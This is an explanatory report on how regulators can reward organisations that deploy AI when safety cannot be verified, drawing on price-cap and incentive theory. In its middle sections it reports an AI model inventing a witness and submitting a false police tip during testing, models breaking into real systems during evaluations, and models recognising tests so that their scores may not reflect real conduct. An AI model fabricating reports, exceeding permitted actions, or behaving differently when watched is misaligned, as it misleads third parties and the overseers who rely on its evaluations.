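# Incentives for organisations that deploy AI when safety cannot be measured or priced

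## Why is the safety of an AI deployer hard to measure and hard to price?

An AI deployer is an organisation, such as a bank, hospital, software company or government office, that uses an AI system in its own operations or offers one to others in a product or service. Customers and funders pay deployers for work that is easy to count, such as calls answered or invoices processed, but hardly anyone pays them for avoiding accidents.

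Regulatory economists have studied for decades how governments should pay and constrain firms that know more than their regulators do, mostly in electricity, telephones and health care. The usual instruments are price caps, repayment of costs, bonuses and fines. Each must depend on a quantity that an outsider can observe and, if the firm disputes it, prove. There are many such quantities for a deployer's costs but few for its safety.

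### One insurer and the people around it

A hypothetical health insurer uses an AI agent to decide a million claims a year. An agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. This one reads the doctor's notes, compares them with the policy, and approves or refuses the claim. A developer trained the underlying model and sells access to it. The insurer is the deployer, and the claims staff who set the agent its tasks are the users. Employers buy the insurer's policies for their workforce, and a public regulator supervises the insurer. Patients and hospitals are third parties. A wrong refusal harms them, although they had no say in buying the model and little or none in buying the policy.

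The insurer's accountants can calculate exactly what it costs to handle a claim. If the agent cuts that cost from $12 to $2, the saving appears in the next quarterly accounts. Most wrongful denials are never recorded as errors, because a patient who gives up and goes without treatment looks the same in the files as one whose claim deserved refusal. Appeals reveal some errors, but only from people who knew they could appeal and had the strength to do it, so a low appeal rate can result from good decisions or from discouraged patients.

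Economists call a fact observable if a party can see it, and verifiable if that party can also prove it to a court or regulator, so that a payment or penalty can depend on it. The insurer's medical director may notice that reviewing doctors now approve the agent's refusals after only a glance. She has observed a decline in care, but she might have great trouble proving it to a judge, because the log shows a doctor's approval on every file.

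The insurer's safety effort is the spending, staff time and restraint that lower the chance or size of harm, such as assigning a second doctor to every refused cancer claim or keeping the agent away from urgent cases altogether. Its safety output is the harm that this effort prevents. A regulator can sometimes count the doctors, but to count the denials they prevented, it would have to know what the agent would have decided without them.

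The insurer also knows things about itself, such as how its pilot runs went, that an employer comparing policies does not. This creates a risk of adverse selection, in which the firms keenest to sell may be the ones with most to hide. Moral hazard arises after the employer has signed, when the insurer takes actions the employer cannot see, such as cutting the time a doctor spends on each refusal. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), finds the same two problems between an organisation and the AI agent it uses. Before launch, the organisation has limited knowledge of how a general-purpose agent will cope with a specialised task. Afterwards, it may struggle to tell whether the agent did the work effectively and ethically. Kolt adds that goals that are hard to build into a performance metric beforehand are likely to be hard to measure later.

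So the insurer may be unable to tell the regulator how safe it is, even if it wants to. In textbook adverse selection, the firm knows its own risks but does not disclose them. Here nobody has some of the missing information, so a scheme that induces firms to reveal what they know cannot obtain it.

The agent's own conduct is also affected by the fact that some results are easier to measure than others. Kolt gives the example of an AI agent that runs an online business at a profit while engaging in dubious practices. It is far easier to measure the profit than to measure whether the agent avoids such practices. Similarly, an agent told to hold down the insurer's spending could do so by refusing claims that a careful doctor would have approved.

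### What a clean record proves about a rare event

Some of the insurer's errors are common, and these are hard to measure mainly because checking decisions is expensive. Suppose independent doctors re-decide a random sample of 1,000 refusals and judge 50 of them wrong. The regulator can then estimate that 5% of refusals are wrong, give or take about 1.4 percentage points, and compare that with last year's estimate. This method works, even though doctors disagree with one another and their time is expensive.

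It stops working when the harm is rare. Say the insurer worries most about the refusal of an urgent treatment to a patient who then dies. It runs the agent on 1,000 past urgent cases and finds no such error. If the true chance of a fatal error is *p* in each case, and the cases are independent of one another, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

(1 − *p*)^1000

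If an AI system has a probability *p* of making a fatal error in each independent trial, its chance of completing 1,000 trials without one is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. This is the upper limit on the risk at 95% confidence, because a system with any higher risk would pass the test less than one time in twenty. By the rule of three, the upper limit after *n* trials without an accident is about 3/*n*. An insurer that decides 100,000 urgent claims a year could pass this test and still make up to 300 fatal errors annually. It would need about 300,000 clean trials to bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000.

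A regulator who wants to reward the safer of two firms has an even harder task. Suppose one insurer has a true risk of 1 in 10,000 per case and its rival has a risk of 1 in 100,000. Over 1,000 cases a year, the riskier firm will have a clean record about 90% of the time and the safer firm about 99% of the time. If the regulator initially thought either firm equally likely to be the safer one, seeing a clean year from one of them would raise the probability that it was the safer firm from 50% to only 52%. Both firms would earn a bonus for clean records in about nine years out of ten.

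These calculations understate the tester's difficulty because they assume that past cases resemble future ones, that someone notices every error, and that the system stays the same. If reviewers catch only one fatal error in ten, 1,000 cases with no detected fatal error are compatible with a risk of about 3 in 100. A developer may also replace its model several times a year, and trials of the old version are at best indirect evidence about the new one.

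### Harm that arrives late or goes unseen

Harm from an AI system can come to light years after the decision that caused it. If an AI agent's error causes a patient to miss a scan this spring, the patient may learn of the tumour only in two years. By then the deployer will have renewed its insurance policy twice, the manager who introduced the agent will have received her bonus, and the developer will have withdrawn the model. A yearly payment that depends on that year's recorded harm will therefore mostly reflect decisions made under an earlier system.

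Other harm goes unnoticed by the person it affects. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model filled in the form as someone who might have information. It claimed to have seen a person matching the description near a street named on the page, but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect.

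The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Detection therefore took 72 days, and notification took another nine. The department called the delay "unacceptable", but its own records had held the tip since July, with nothing to show that a machine had written it, and officers found it only after Anthropic told them about it.

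Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the Philadelphia case and similar ones as "minimal", and the spam marking supports this for Philadelphia. Outsiders have to take the company's word for most of the other cases, because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In the Philadelphia case, the victim learned of the harm from the firm that had caused it. A firm that had not looked for the harm, or had not disclosed it, would have kept a clean record.

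Searching for safety failures is hard work, even for a company that holds every log. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had broken into real systems, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, and discovered a fourth break-in from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious. The false tip, which was less serious, came to light 19 days after Anthropic published that result.

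Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This restraint is a safety effort with a fairly clear drawback, since a test without the live web is a poorer guide to behaviour on the live web. Its benefit is the false tips and stray forms that public offices will no longer receive, which nobody will ever be able to count.

### Whose fault, and under whose eyes

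Even when harm comes to light, its cause may stay in doubt. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, published by The Pulse of NH, quotes passages of Anthropic's report on the instructions given to Haiku 4.5. They forbade logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but left the model free to submit forms. One can blame the model for inventing a witness or the people who wrote the instructions for leaving that gap. In the Philadelphia case, the choice mattered little financially because Anthropic was both developer and deployer. In the insurer's case, the model and the instructions come from separate companies. Each has a reason to blame the other, and both can blame the clerk who approved the letter or the doctor who filled in the form badly.

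Illness adds further uncertainty because some patients die even with treatment. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of survival from 60% to 70%, and the agent wrongly refuses it to 100 patients. About 40 of them die, of whom 30 would have died anyway. A statistician can attribute ten deaths to the refusals, but no one can say which ten. For any one patient who died, the odds are three to one that the refusal made no difference, so the family cannot prove harm even though it is measurable across the group.

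Testing should avoid some of these problems, since the tester controls the conditions and knows the right answers, provided the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5, published when the model was released, describes tests in which the model had the chance to do serious wrong, such as framing someone for financial crimes. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company declined to give full results because the model had often said outright that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its conduct there to represent what it would do in a real situation. The Jerusalem Post later reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had achieved perfect scores on the company's evaluations of agentic misalignment, which check whether a model resorts to acts such as blackmail while working on its own. If a model can recognise a test,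 a perfect score could mean that it behaves well everywhere or only in tests. The false tip doesn't settle which is true, because those evaluations did not concern made-up witness statements, but it does illustrate a narrower limit, that a score covers only the situations somebody thought to include.

Models can also mistake real systems for a test. In the four break-ins, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to real systems. Firms, like models, can recognise when they are being tested. For example, an insurer that knows which month's refusals the regulator will sample can put its best doctors on that month's files and pass the test without becoming safer.

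### Why safety has no market price

One reason buyers don't pay for safety as they do for comfort or speed is that they cannot recognise it. George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars, "The Market for 'Lemons'", works out the consequence, which is much the same for the insurer. Suppose an employer would pay $30 a year more per worker for a policy under which doctors properly check the agent's refusals, and the checking costs the insurer $20. Both sides would gain from the deal. But every insurer promises proper checks, and the employer believes that only half of them are telling the truth, so it will pay at most $15 extra. Careful insurers lose $5 on each worker, so they drop the checks or leave the market. As the share of honest promises falls, employers offer even less, until nobody sells a policy that employers wanted and insurers could have supplied at a profit. If the insurer is also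 paid a fixed sum and keeps whatever it saves, it has even more reason to drop the checks.

Good information would fix that failure. If a trustworthy inspector could tell careful insurers from careless ones, the $30 price would return, and so would the checks.

An inspector cannot help when the harm falls on people outside the sale. Suppose a further check would cost $100,000 a year and prevent $300,000 of harm. Without the check, $60,000 of that harm would fall on the insurer and the employers it serves. The other $240,000 would fall on hospitals that treat patients without being paid and on relatives who give up work to nurse them. The insurer and employers may understand all of this and still decline to spend $100,000 to save themselves $60,000. The Philadelphia police were in the same position as the hospitals. They had bought nothing from Anthropic for the July test, so they had no contract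 to cancel or price to renegotiate.

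## How do price caps and cost-based payment change what a firm does?

Governments limit what electricity and telephone companies charge because their customers often cannot buy elsewhere. A regulator can find out what such a company spent, because an auditor can check its wage records and invoices, but it is much harder to find out how little the company could have spent. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, attribute the firm's better knowledge of its costs to its greater resources and its daily contact with its own production and customers.

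The regulator can let prices follow recorded costs or set them in advance, and the choice affects how hard the firm tries to cut its costs. To isolate that effect, suppose every firm supplies a service of the same fixed quality.

### Paying a return on capital

The traditional American form of cost-based regulation is rate-of-return regulation. The regulator adds a fair return on the firm's capital to its running costs and sets prices that should bring in the total. Green (1997), in *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?*, explains that investors face little risk because a firm whose profits fall too low can ask for new prices, while customers know that profits should not rise too high. But managers have little reason to economise when lower costs lead to lower prices.

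Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, identified a more specific distortion, which arises when regulators let a firm earn more than its cost of capital, the return investors demand before they will provide money. Regulators tend to allow a little more because they cannot measure that cost exactly. The firm then earns a small profit on each extra dollar of capital but none on an extra dollar of wages.

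Suppose a telephone company can connect calls by hiring operators for $50,000 a year or by buying a $1 million switchboard that never wears out. Investors demand a 6% return, so the switchboard costs $60,000 a year, which is more than the operators. But the regulator allows the company to earn 8% on the money it invests. Hiring operators would earn the company no profit, because customers would pay only the $50,000 cost. The company buys the switchboard instead, because customers then pay $80,000 a year, which leaves $20,000 in extra profit after investors receive their $60,000.

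*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a university lecture note, explains why lowering the allowed return towards the firm's 6% cost of capital makes overinvestment worse. The firm's extra profit is the margin over 6% multiplied by its capital, so when the margin is thin, it needs a lot of capital to earn much extra profit. At exactly 6%, every production method earns the same profit, and the firm has no reason to choose the cheapest. Audits of investment projects and delays in granting price rises help limit overinvestment. According to the lecture note, the evidence broadly suggests that firms do overinvest, though differences between types of plant make comparisons difficult.

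### Littlechild's price cap

In 1982 the British government was preparing to sell British Telecom (BT), the state telephone company. The Department of Industry wanted to limit its rate of return, while Alan Walters, the prime minister's economic adviser, proposed a levy on profits that would fall as output grew. The minister asked Stephen Littlechild, a professor at Birmingham, to judge between the two proposals. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, Littlechild (2024) recalls that he could recommend neither. He turned to the terms of a planned BT bond, under which the company was to keep its price rises two percentage points below inflation.

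His proposal was a price cap, which limits the yearly increase in the average price of a basket of services:

price increase ≤ RPI − X

RPI is inflation in the retail price index, and X is a number that the government or regulator sets. If inflation is 5% and X is 3, the average price can rise by up to 2%. X stayed the same for five years, whatever BT's costs and profits were (Cowan 2002, *Price-cap regulation*). If BT cut its costs by £1 in that time, it kept the £1.

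Littlechild expected the government and BT to agree on X within weeks, but they took about 15 months. The Treasury wanted between 3 and 5, or perhaps as much as 7.5, and BT wanted zero or at most 1. They settled on 3, after widening the basket to include long-distance calls. A week after the government published the proposal, the MP Tim Eggar warned that the formula assumed BT was already reasonably efficient and that its equipment would not become much cheaper (Hansard, 1983). If those assumptions were wrong, BT could earn large profits without doing anything remarkable.

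### Both schemes on one scale

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a model in 1986 that covers both kinds of regulation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to Tirole's Nobel prize, sets it out. The firm's recorded cost is

C = β − e

where β is its underlying cost and e is the amount its managers save through effort. The regulator sees C but neither of its parts. A low recorded cost may therefore come from hard work or from good luck.

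Effort has its own cost, e²/2, which includes long hours and arguments with suppliers and does not appear in the accounts. Savings are easy at first and become steadily harder.

Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, writes the revenue that the regulator allows as

R = a + (1 − b)C

Here *a* is a fixed payment and *b* is the share of each extra dollar of cost that the firm bears. Economists call *b* the power of the incentive scheme. It is 0 when the regulator repays all costs and 1 under a fixed price. The firm's profit, after its recorded cost and the cost of effort, is

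R − C − e²/2 = a − bβ + be − e²/2

The firm earns *b* for each extra dollar it saves, and the effort needed to save that dollar costs it *e*, so it stops adding effort when e = b. The most efficient level is e = 1, where saving another dollar would take a dollar's worth of effort.

Suppose two firms handle insurance claims at prices set by a regulator. One has an underlying cost of $10 a claim and the other $9, but the regulator does not know which is which. It needs both to stay in business, so it sets *a* just high enough for the $10 firm to break even.

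| Firm's share *b* | Effort *e* | Price paid to the $10 firm | Price paid to the $9 firm | Average price | Profit of the $9 firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10.00 | $9.00 | $9.50 | $0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $9.625 | $9.125 | $9.375 | $0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | $9.50 | $9.50 | $9.50 | $1.00 |

When *b* is 0, neither firm saves anything. When *b* is 1, each cuts its recorded cost by $1 at an effort cost of 50 cents, for a net gain of 50 cents a claim. When *b* is 0.5, each saves 50 cents at an effort cost of 12.5 cents. The net gain of 37.5 cents is three quarters of the maximum, because each firm makes the easiest savings first.

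The fixed price leaves the $9 firm with a profit of $1 a claim because the price has to cover the costs of a less fortunate firm. Both firms worked equally hard, so this profit does not reward effort. Economists call such a profit a rent, and in this example it is always *b* times the $1 difference in underlying cost.

Customers pay least when *b*, the share of cost repaid, is 0.5. Cowan derives a general formula for this share. For a regulator who cares only about customers, it equals the highest possible underlying cost minus the average, which here is $10 minus $9.50, or 0.5. The less certain the regulator is about underlying costs, the larger the share it should repay. A regulator who valued the firm's profits as highly as customers' savings would choose the pure cap, because rent would then only move money from customers to the firm.

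### Letting firms choose their contract

The regulator can do better by offering a menu of contracts. Suppose each claims firm may choose between full repayment of its costs and a fixed price of $8.55 a claim. The $10 firm would have a total cost of $9.50 even with its best effort, so it chooses repayment. The $9 firm can cut its total cost to $8.50, so it takes the fixed price and earns 5 cents a claim. The average price falls to about $9.28, lower than in any row of the table.

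The menu works because repaying the $10 firm's costs keeps it in business, so the regulator can offer a much lower fixed price. But the $10 firm now makes no effort to cut those costs.

When there are many possible levels of cost, Laffont and Tirole's best menu has many contracts, and contracts with a larger *b* offer a larger fixed payment. The firm with the lowest underlying cost chooses a fixed price, and firms with higher underlying costs choose to bear smaller shares of their costs. All firms except those with the highest underlying cost still earn some rent. To design the menu, the regulator must know how likely each level of cost is, which is hard to find out. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 2003 result by William Rogerson that a menu of two contracts, repayment and a fixed price, can always achieve at least three quarters of the full menu's social surplus. His result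 assumes that underlying costs are evenly spread and that the cost of effort is quadratic, as it is here.

If similar firms serve separate areas, the regulator can instead use each as a yardstick for the others. Andrei Shleifer showed in 1985 how this would work with identical firms. If both claims firms had an underlying cost of $10, the regulator would pay each one the other's recorded cost plus 50 cents for effort. Neither could raise its own price by spending more, so both would make the full effort, and neither would earn a rent. But real firms differ. An electricity company with scattered rural customers needs more cable per customer than one in a city, and the regulator has to estimate how much of the cost difference this explains.

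### What a price review does to this year's savings

A cap lasts only until the next price review. In 2002, Cowan put the usual interval between reviews, called the regulatory lag, at four or five years in Britain and about two in the United States. When BT's first cap ended, the regulator raised X from 3 to 4.5. Green explains that the regulator used a financial model to choose a figure that would bring BT's predicted return down to its cost of capital by the end of the new period. This is close to a rate-of-return calculation, but the fixed review dates and the regulator's freedom to disregard excessive costs gave BT a stronger reason to cut costs than rate-of-return regulation would have.

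The lag between reviews determines how much a saving is worth to the firm. Suppose a company finds a way to save £1 million a year for 20 years, and each review passes all known savings to customers. If it acts at the start of a five-year cap, it keeps the first five years' savings, worth about 35% of the total value at a 5% discount rate. With a two-year cap, it keeps about 15%. If it acts in the last year before a review, it keeps only about 8%. Even a pure price cap therefore has much less power for lasting savings than its nominal *b* of 1. Joskow reports that British firms seemed to cut costs hardest early in each period and ease off as the review approached.

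If a firm's savings today lower its price cap tomorrow, the firm has a reason to hold back on cutting costs. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole studied a regulator who can make contracts for only one period at a time. They proved that no first-period offer could lead every type of firm to reveal its underlying cost, because the regulator would use that information to remove the firm's profit in the next period. A regulator can therefore gain by promising to review prices rarely, provided that firms believe the promise.

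Littlechild found such a promise hard to keep as Britain's electricity regulator. In 1990 the government sold twelve regional electricity companies with generous five-year caps, some of which let prices rise by 2.5 points more than inflation. Profits rose sharply, and by 1992 newspapers and a parliamentary committee were demanding early cuts. He refused, arguing that companies would stop looking for savings if he took the gains away early. In August 1994 he proposed cuts averaging 14% for April 1995, followed by real-terms cuts of 2% a year. Share prices rose, which critics took as proof that he had been too lenient.

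Then Northern Electric, one of the twelve, tried to fend off a takeover by promising its shareholders a payment worth twice what the government had sold the company for. Littlechild reopened the review in March 1995 and later made a further one-off cut of 10 to 13%. By his own account, he looked for a new justification to tighten the cap to address public concern. He now thinks he should probably have secured something for customers earlier.

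The companies' combined operating costs fell by about 20% in real terms between 1994/95 and 1997/98, according to figures Littlechild quotes. Over about a decade, two rounds of price controls cut distribution prices by more than half in real terms. But the companies had a great deal of slack, having just left some forty years of state ownership, and Littlechild credits private ownership as well as the cap. In the decade after those price cuts, prices did not fall significantly on average.

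One compromise is earnings sharing, in which the firm keeps its profits within a set band and shares anything outside it with customers. Green objects that this weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs and requires an audit of those costs every year. American states tried it for local telephone companies before moving to price caps. Cowan reproduces a count by Chunrong Ai and David Sappington in which all 50 states used rate-of-return regulation in 1985. In 1993, 22 used earnings sharing, but by 1999 only one did, while 35 used price caps. Ai and Sappington found lower costs under both earnings sharing and price caps where there was enough local competition, but no difference in household call charges.

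Regulators also mix the schemes because firms cannot control some of their costs. California capped the retail prices of its electricity distributors while requiring them to buy all their power on the wholesale spot market. When wholesale prices rose far above the cap in 2000 and 2001, the distributors quickly went bankrupt. British Gas's arrangement was safer: it passed changes in the cost of gas on to customers and capped the rest of the price.

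Britain's current controls on energy networks combine most of these devices. The *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), from the energy regulator Ofgem, sets terms from April 2026 to March 2031. The gas transmission company bears 39% of any overspending against its allowance and keeps 39% of any saving, so its *b* is 0.39. For local gas networks, the figure is 50%, according to the consultancy Oxera (2025). Ofgem also expects every network to become 1% more efficient each year, much like the X in a price cap, and can reopen some allowances before the five years end. The controls still include an allowed return on capital. National Grid reports that this is a real 6.12% on shareholders' money in its electricity transmission business.

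All of these calculations assume that quality is fixed, so they treat a dollar of lower cost as a dollar saved. That assumption fails when the quality is safety. A claims firm can save a dollar by negotiating a cheaper software licence or by letting its doctors skip the check on a refused claim, and its accounts will show the same saving either way.

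## Why do strong cost incentives reduce safety that no one can verify?

The cost model needs one more term to show what happens to the doctors' checks. Let s be the amount the claims firm spends on safety per claim. Its recorded cost becomes

C = β − e + s

where β is still the firm's underlying cost and e the amount its managers save through effort. The accounts record the doctors' wages but not their care, so suppose that the regulator can make its payments depend on C and on nothing else. A low C may now also come from careless refusals.

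### Sharing the cost of care

Suppose that a hypothetical firm prevents 2√s dollars of harm by spending s dollars per claim on safety. Spending 25 cents prevents $1 of harm, spending $1 prevents $2, and spending $4 prevents $4, so each extra dollar prevents less harm than the one before. The firm gets half of this benefit, √s, because a reputation for care wins it business in markets that the regulator does not control. Patients and hospitals get the other half.

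Society does best at s = 1, where one more dollar of spending would prevent just one more dollar of harm. The firm makes a different calculation. It bears the share b of each extra dollar it spends, so safety is worth √s − bs to it, and this is largest when

s = (0.5/b)²

The firm still chooses e = b, as it did before the model included safety. Total welfare in the table is the net saving from effort plus the harm prevented, minus the safety spending. All amounts are in dollars per claim.

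| Firm's share *b* | Safety spending *s* | Net gain from cost-cutting | Net gain from safety | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 1.00 | 1.375 |
| 0.1 | 25.00 | 0.095 | −15.00 | −14.9 |

Under a fixed price, the firm pays the full cost of each dollar spent on safety but gets half of the benefit, so it stops at 25 cents. When b, the firm's share of the cost, is 0.5, the firm pays half the cost and gets half the benefit, so it spends exactly what society wants. The best value of b is slightly higher, about 0.58, because a small cut in safety spending does little damage near the right level, while the stronger incentive still brings a meaningful saving elsewhere.

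Repaying more than this soon becomes very wasteful. When b is 0.1, the firm spends $25 on each claim to prevent $10 of harm, because it bears only $2.50 of that. If b were 0, the firm would have no reason to limit its spending.

The regulator in this example values profits as highly as customers' savings, so it would choose a pure price cap if the model left out safety. It repays 42 cents of each dollar of cost only because it cannot verify safety. A regulator that also wanted to limit the rents of low-cost firms would repay a little more.

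The result depends heavily on k, the firm's share of the benefit from preventing harm. The firm chooses s = (k/b)², which is the right amount only when b equals k. Under a pure price cap, a firm that gained the full benefit of its own safety would spend the right amount, $1 a claim, but a firm that gained a tenth of it would spend one cent. To bring the second firm's spending close to $1, the regulator would have to lower b to about 0.1, and would lose about four fifths of the gain from cost-cutting.

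The problem is much easier when quality is verifiable. Auray, Mariotti and Moizeau (2007), in *Dynamic Regulation of Quality*, give the examples of power cuts, which a regulator can count at almost no cost, and the chemical content of tap water. The regulator can then pay for quality separately. Ovaere (2017), in *Cost-Efficiency and Quality Regulation of a Public Utility*, studies schemes that add a payment for quality above a target, equal to a share b_q of its value to customers. The company improves its quality until

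b_q × (value of a little more quality) = b × (cost of a little more quality)

Norway's electricity networks bore 0.6 of any extra cost and received 0.6 of the value of any extra reliability. Because the two shares were equal, the best choice for the network was also the best for society. British electricity transmission companies bore about half of any extra cost but received the full value of extra reliability, which the regulator put at £16,000 for each megawatt-hour of lost supply. Such a company gains from spending up to about £2 to give customers £1 of reliability, so Ovaere's model predicts too much reliability. For safety that nobody can verify, the regulator has to set b_q, the firm's share of the value of quality, at zero. The firm's only reward for that safety is then whatever it gets from elsewhere.

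### Quality that customers discover too late

Customers can supply some of the reward for quality if they notice it. In *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) studied a regulated monopoly whose quality no contract can specify. They found that the best incentive scheme depends on when customers learn how good the product is.

Economists call a product an experience good if buyers can judge it only after they have bought it. Today's sales then contain no information about today's quality. The regulator has only one instrument, the rule for repaying costs, with which to both limit costs and protect quality. These aims conflict because a stronger incentive to save money is also a stronger incentive to save it by lowering quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains the result using an impatient manager, who can lower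 quality now without losing any sales until later. The more the regulator cares about quality, the larger the share of costs it should repay. If the manager cares about future sales, the regulator can safely use a stronger cost incentive, because the manager has a reason to protect the product's reputation. In the claims example, that would mean a larger k.

Buyers can judge a search good before they pay, so high sales are a sign of high quality. The regulator can therefore reward the firm for its sales and use the repayment rule to control costs. Laffont and Tirole show that concern for quality may then call for stronger or weaker cost incentives, depending on whether quantity and quality are net complements or net substitutes. If more comfortable trains attract more passengers, quantity and quality are complements. A regulator who wants comfort will also want more journeys, which makes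 saving a dollar on each journey more valuable and argues for a stronger cost incentive. For a telephone helpline, quantity and quality may be substitutes. If better advice solves the problem on the first call, customers need fewer calls, so saving a dollar on each call is worth less and the cost incentive should be weaker.

An insurer's claims decisions are at best an experience good, meaning that buyers can judge their quality only after purchase. An employer may learn in the second year that its workers had trouble with refusals in the first. But many wrongful refusals never come to light, so even a far-sighted insurer would have only a weak commercial reason to check its refusals properly.

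The level of the price matters too, even when the firm bears all its own costs. Weisman (2002), in *Price Regulation and Quality*, models a company under a price cap. The company pays for any improvement in quality and earns its profit margin on the extra sales. Suppose an improvement costs $150 and brings 100 more sales. At a margin of $2 a sale, the company gains $50. If the regulator lowers the cap until the margin is $1, the company would lose $50, so it doesn't make the improvement. The company bears all its own costs in both cases, so the power of the scheme is 1 in each. A regulator that tightens the cap after every review may therefore reduce quality each time, without changing the incentive to cut costs within any one period.

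Weisman found that a company invests more in quality if it also sells related products in competitive markets. A local telephone company with a bad name may lose customers for its long-distance, wireless and internet services, where they can easily switch. But even where the regulator can measure quality, a company that forfeits a share of its revenue for missing a target may invest less in quality. It wants to avoid the penalty, but it also expects to lose part of the revenue that better quality brings in, while still bearing the full cost of the improvement. A penalty on profit does not have this effect in his model because it reduces the company's share of the cost as well, though it also weakens the reason to save money elsewhere.

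### Two tasks and one measure

This report has so far treated safety as something a firm buys, but much of it is attention, which the insurer's staff must divide between careful and fast work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this choice for an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Their results apply equally to a regulator and a firm.

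Take an examiner who puts effort t₁ into settling claims quickly and effort t₂ into getting them right. The work has a personal cost to her of K(t₁, t₂) and brings the insurer a benefit of B(t₁, t₂). The insurer cannot see her effort. It sees only a measure of each task, x₁ and x₂, which equals her effort plus a random error. Her pay is linear in these measures:

pay = F + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

F is a fixed wage, and α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for speed and care. Because the measures contain errors, larger rewards expose her to more luck, and the insurer has to compensate her for that risk. If r is her aversion to risk and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of two unrelated errors, the best contract maximises

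B(t₁, t₂) − K(t₁, t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

given that she will choose the efforts that maximise α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − K(t₁, t₂). The fixed wage drops out because it only moves money from one of them to the other.

Now suppose that the insurer can count settled claims exactly but has no measure of care. It must set α₂ at zero. As long as she still puts some effort into care, the best reward for speed is

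α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (K₁₂/K₂₂)

B₁ is the value of one more unit of effort on speed, and B₂ is the value of one more unit on care. The fraction K₁₂/K₂₂ is the amount of care she gives up when she adds a unit of speed. If a unit of speed is worth $10, a unit of care is worth $8, and each unit of speed reduces care by half a unit, the insurer should pay her $6 per unit of speed, which is the $10 it is worth minus the $4 of care she gives up.

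If care is measured poorly, the result falls between these extremes. The table uses the same values and the personal cost K = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₂. The last term represents the examiner's own wish to do the job properly. Because of it, she would supply 6 units of care even if nobody rewarded her for either task.

| Difficulty of measuring care (*rσ₂²*) | Reward for care | Reward for speed | Effort on care | Effort on speed |
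|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact measure) | $8 | $10 | 12 | 4 |
| 1 | $4 | $8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | $2 | $7 | 6 | 4 |
| No measure | $0 | $6 | 4 | 4 |
| No measure, reward for speed left at $10 | $0 | $10 | 1.3 | 9.3 |

As the measure of care gets worse, the insurer pays less for care, because more of the payment depends on luck. It also reduces the reward for speed, even though it can count claims as accurately as before. If it kept that reward at $10 when it had no measure of care, she would more than double her effort on speed and cut her care by two thirds. Her and the insurer's combined gain would fall from $72 to about $61.

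Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when the best reward for the measured task is zero. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder and can easily check whether he finishes on time, but cannot measure his attention to detail, courtesy or helpful advice. Suppose the job is worthless without attention to detail, an hour spent on detail tires the builder as much as an hour spent on the schedule, and he is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage. At a fixed wage he has no reason to prefer either task, so he will divide those hours as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes work on the schedule pay better, so he puts all his effort there and the job is worthless. A penalty for punctuality would be no better, since he would then neglect the schedule completely. The fixed wage is therefore best, even if the homeowner can measure the finishing date and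 the builder does not mind risk.

This helps to explain why bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction but surprisingly rare in home remodelling, where delays can be just as disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers being better able to specify and monitor the quality of the work. They apply the same reasoning to teachers. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. Some teachers also cheated. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher who had given her class the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

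Strong incentives are less dangerous when they cover both tasks. In the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, a franchisee who owned a restaurant kept at least 90% of its sales revenue, while the manager of a similar company-owned restaurant usually received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The franchisee also owned the restaurant's long-term value, so he would lose money if he let the kitchen decay to improve this month's figures, whereas a manager with the same share of sales would not bear that loss. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as wealth, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the condition from the claims example that a firm can safely bear all its costs if it also receives all the benefit of spending well.

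An employer can also separate the tasks or restrict what staff may do, which avoids some of the conflict without changing anyone's rewards.

### A motive that nobody pays for

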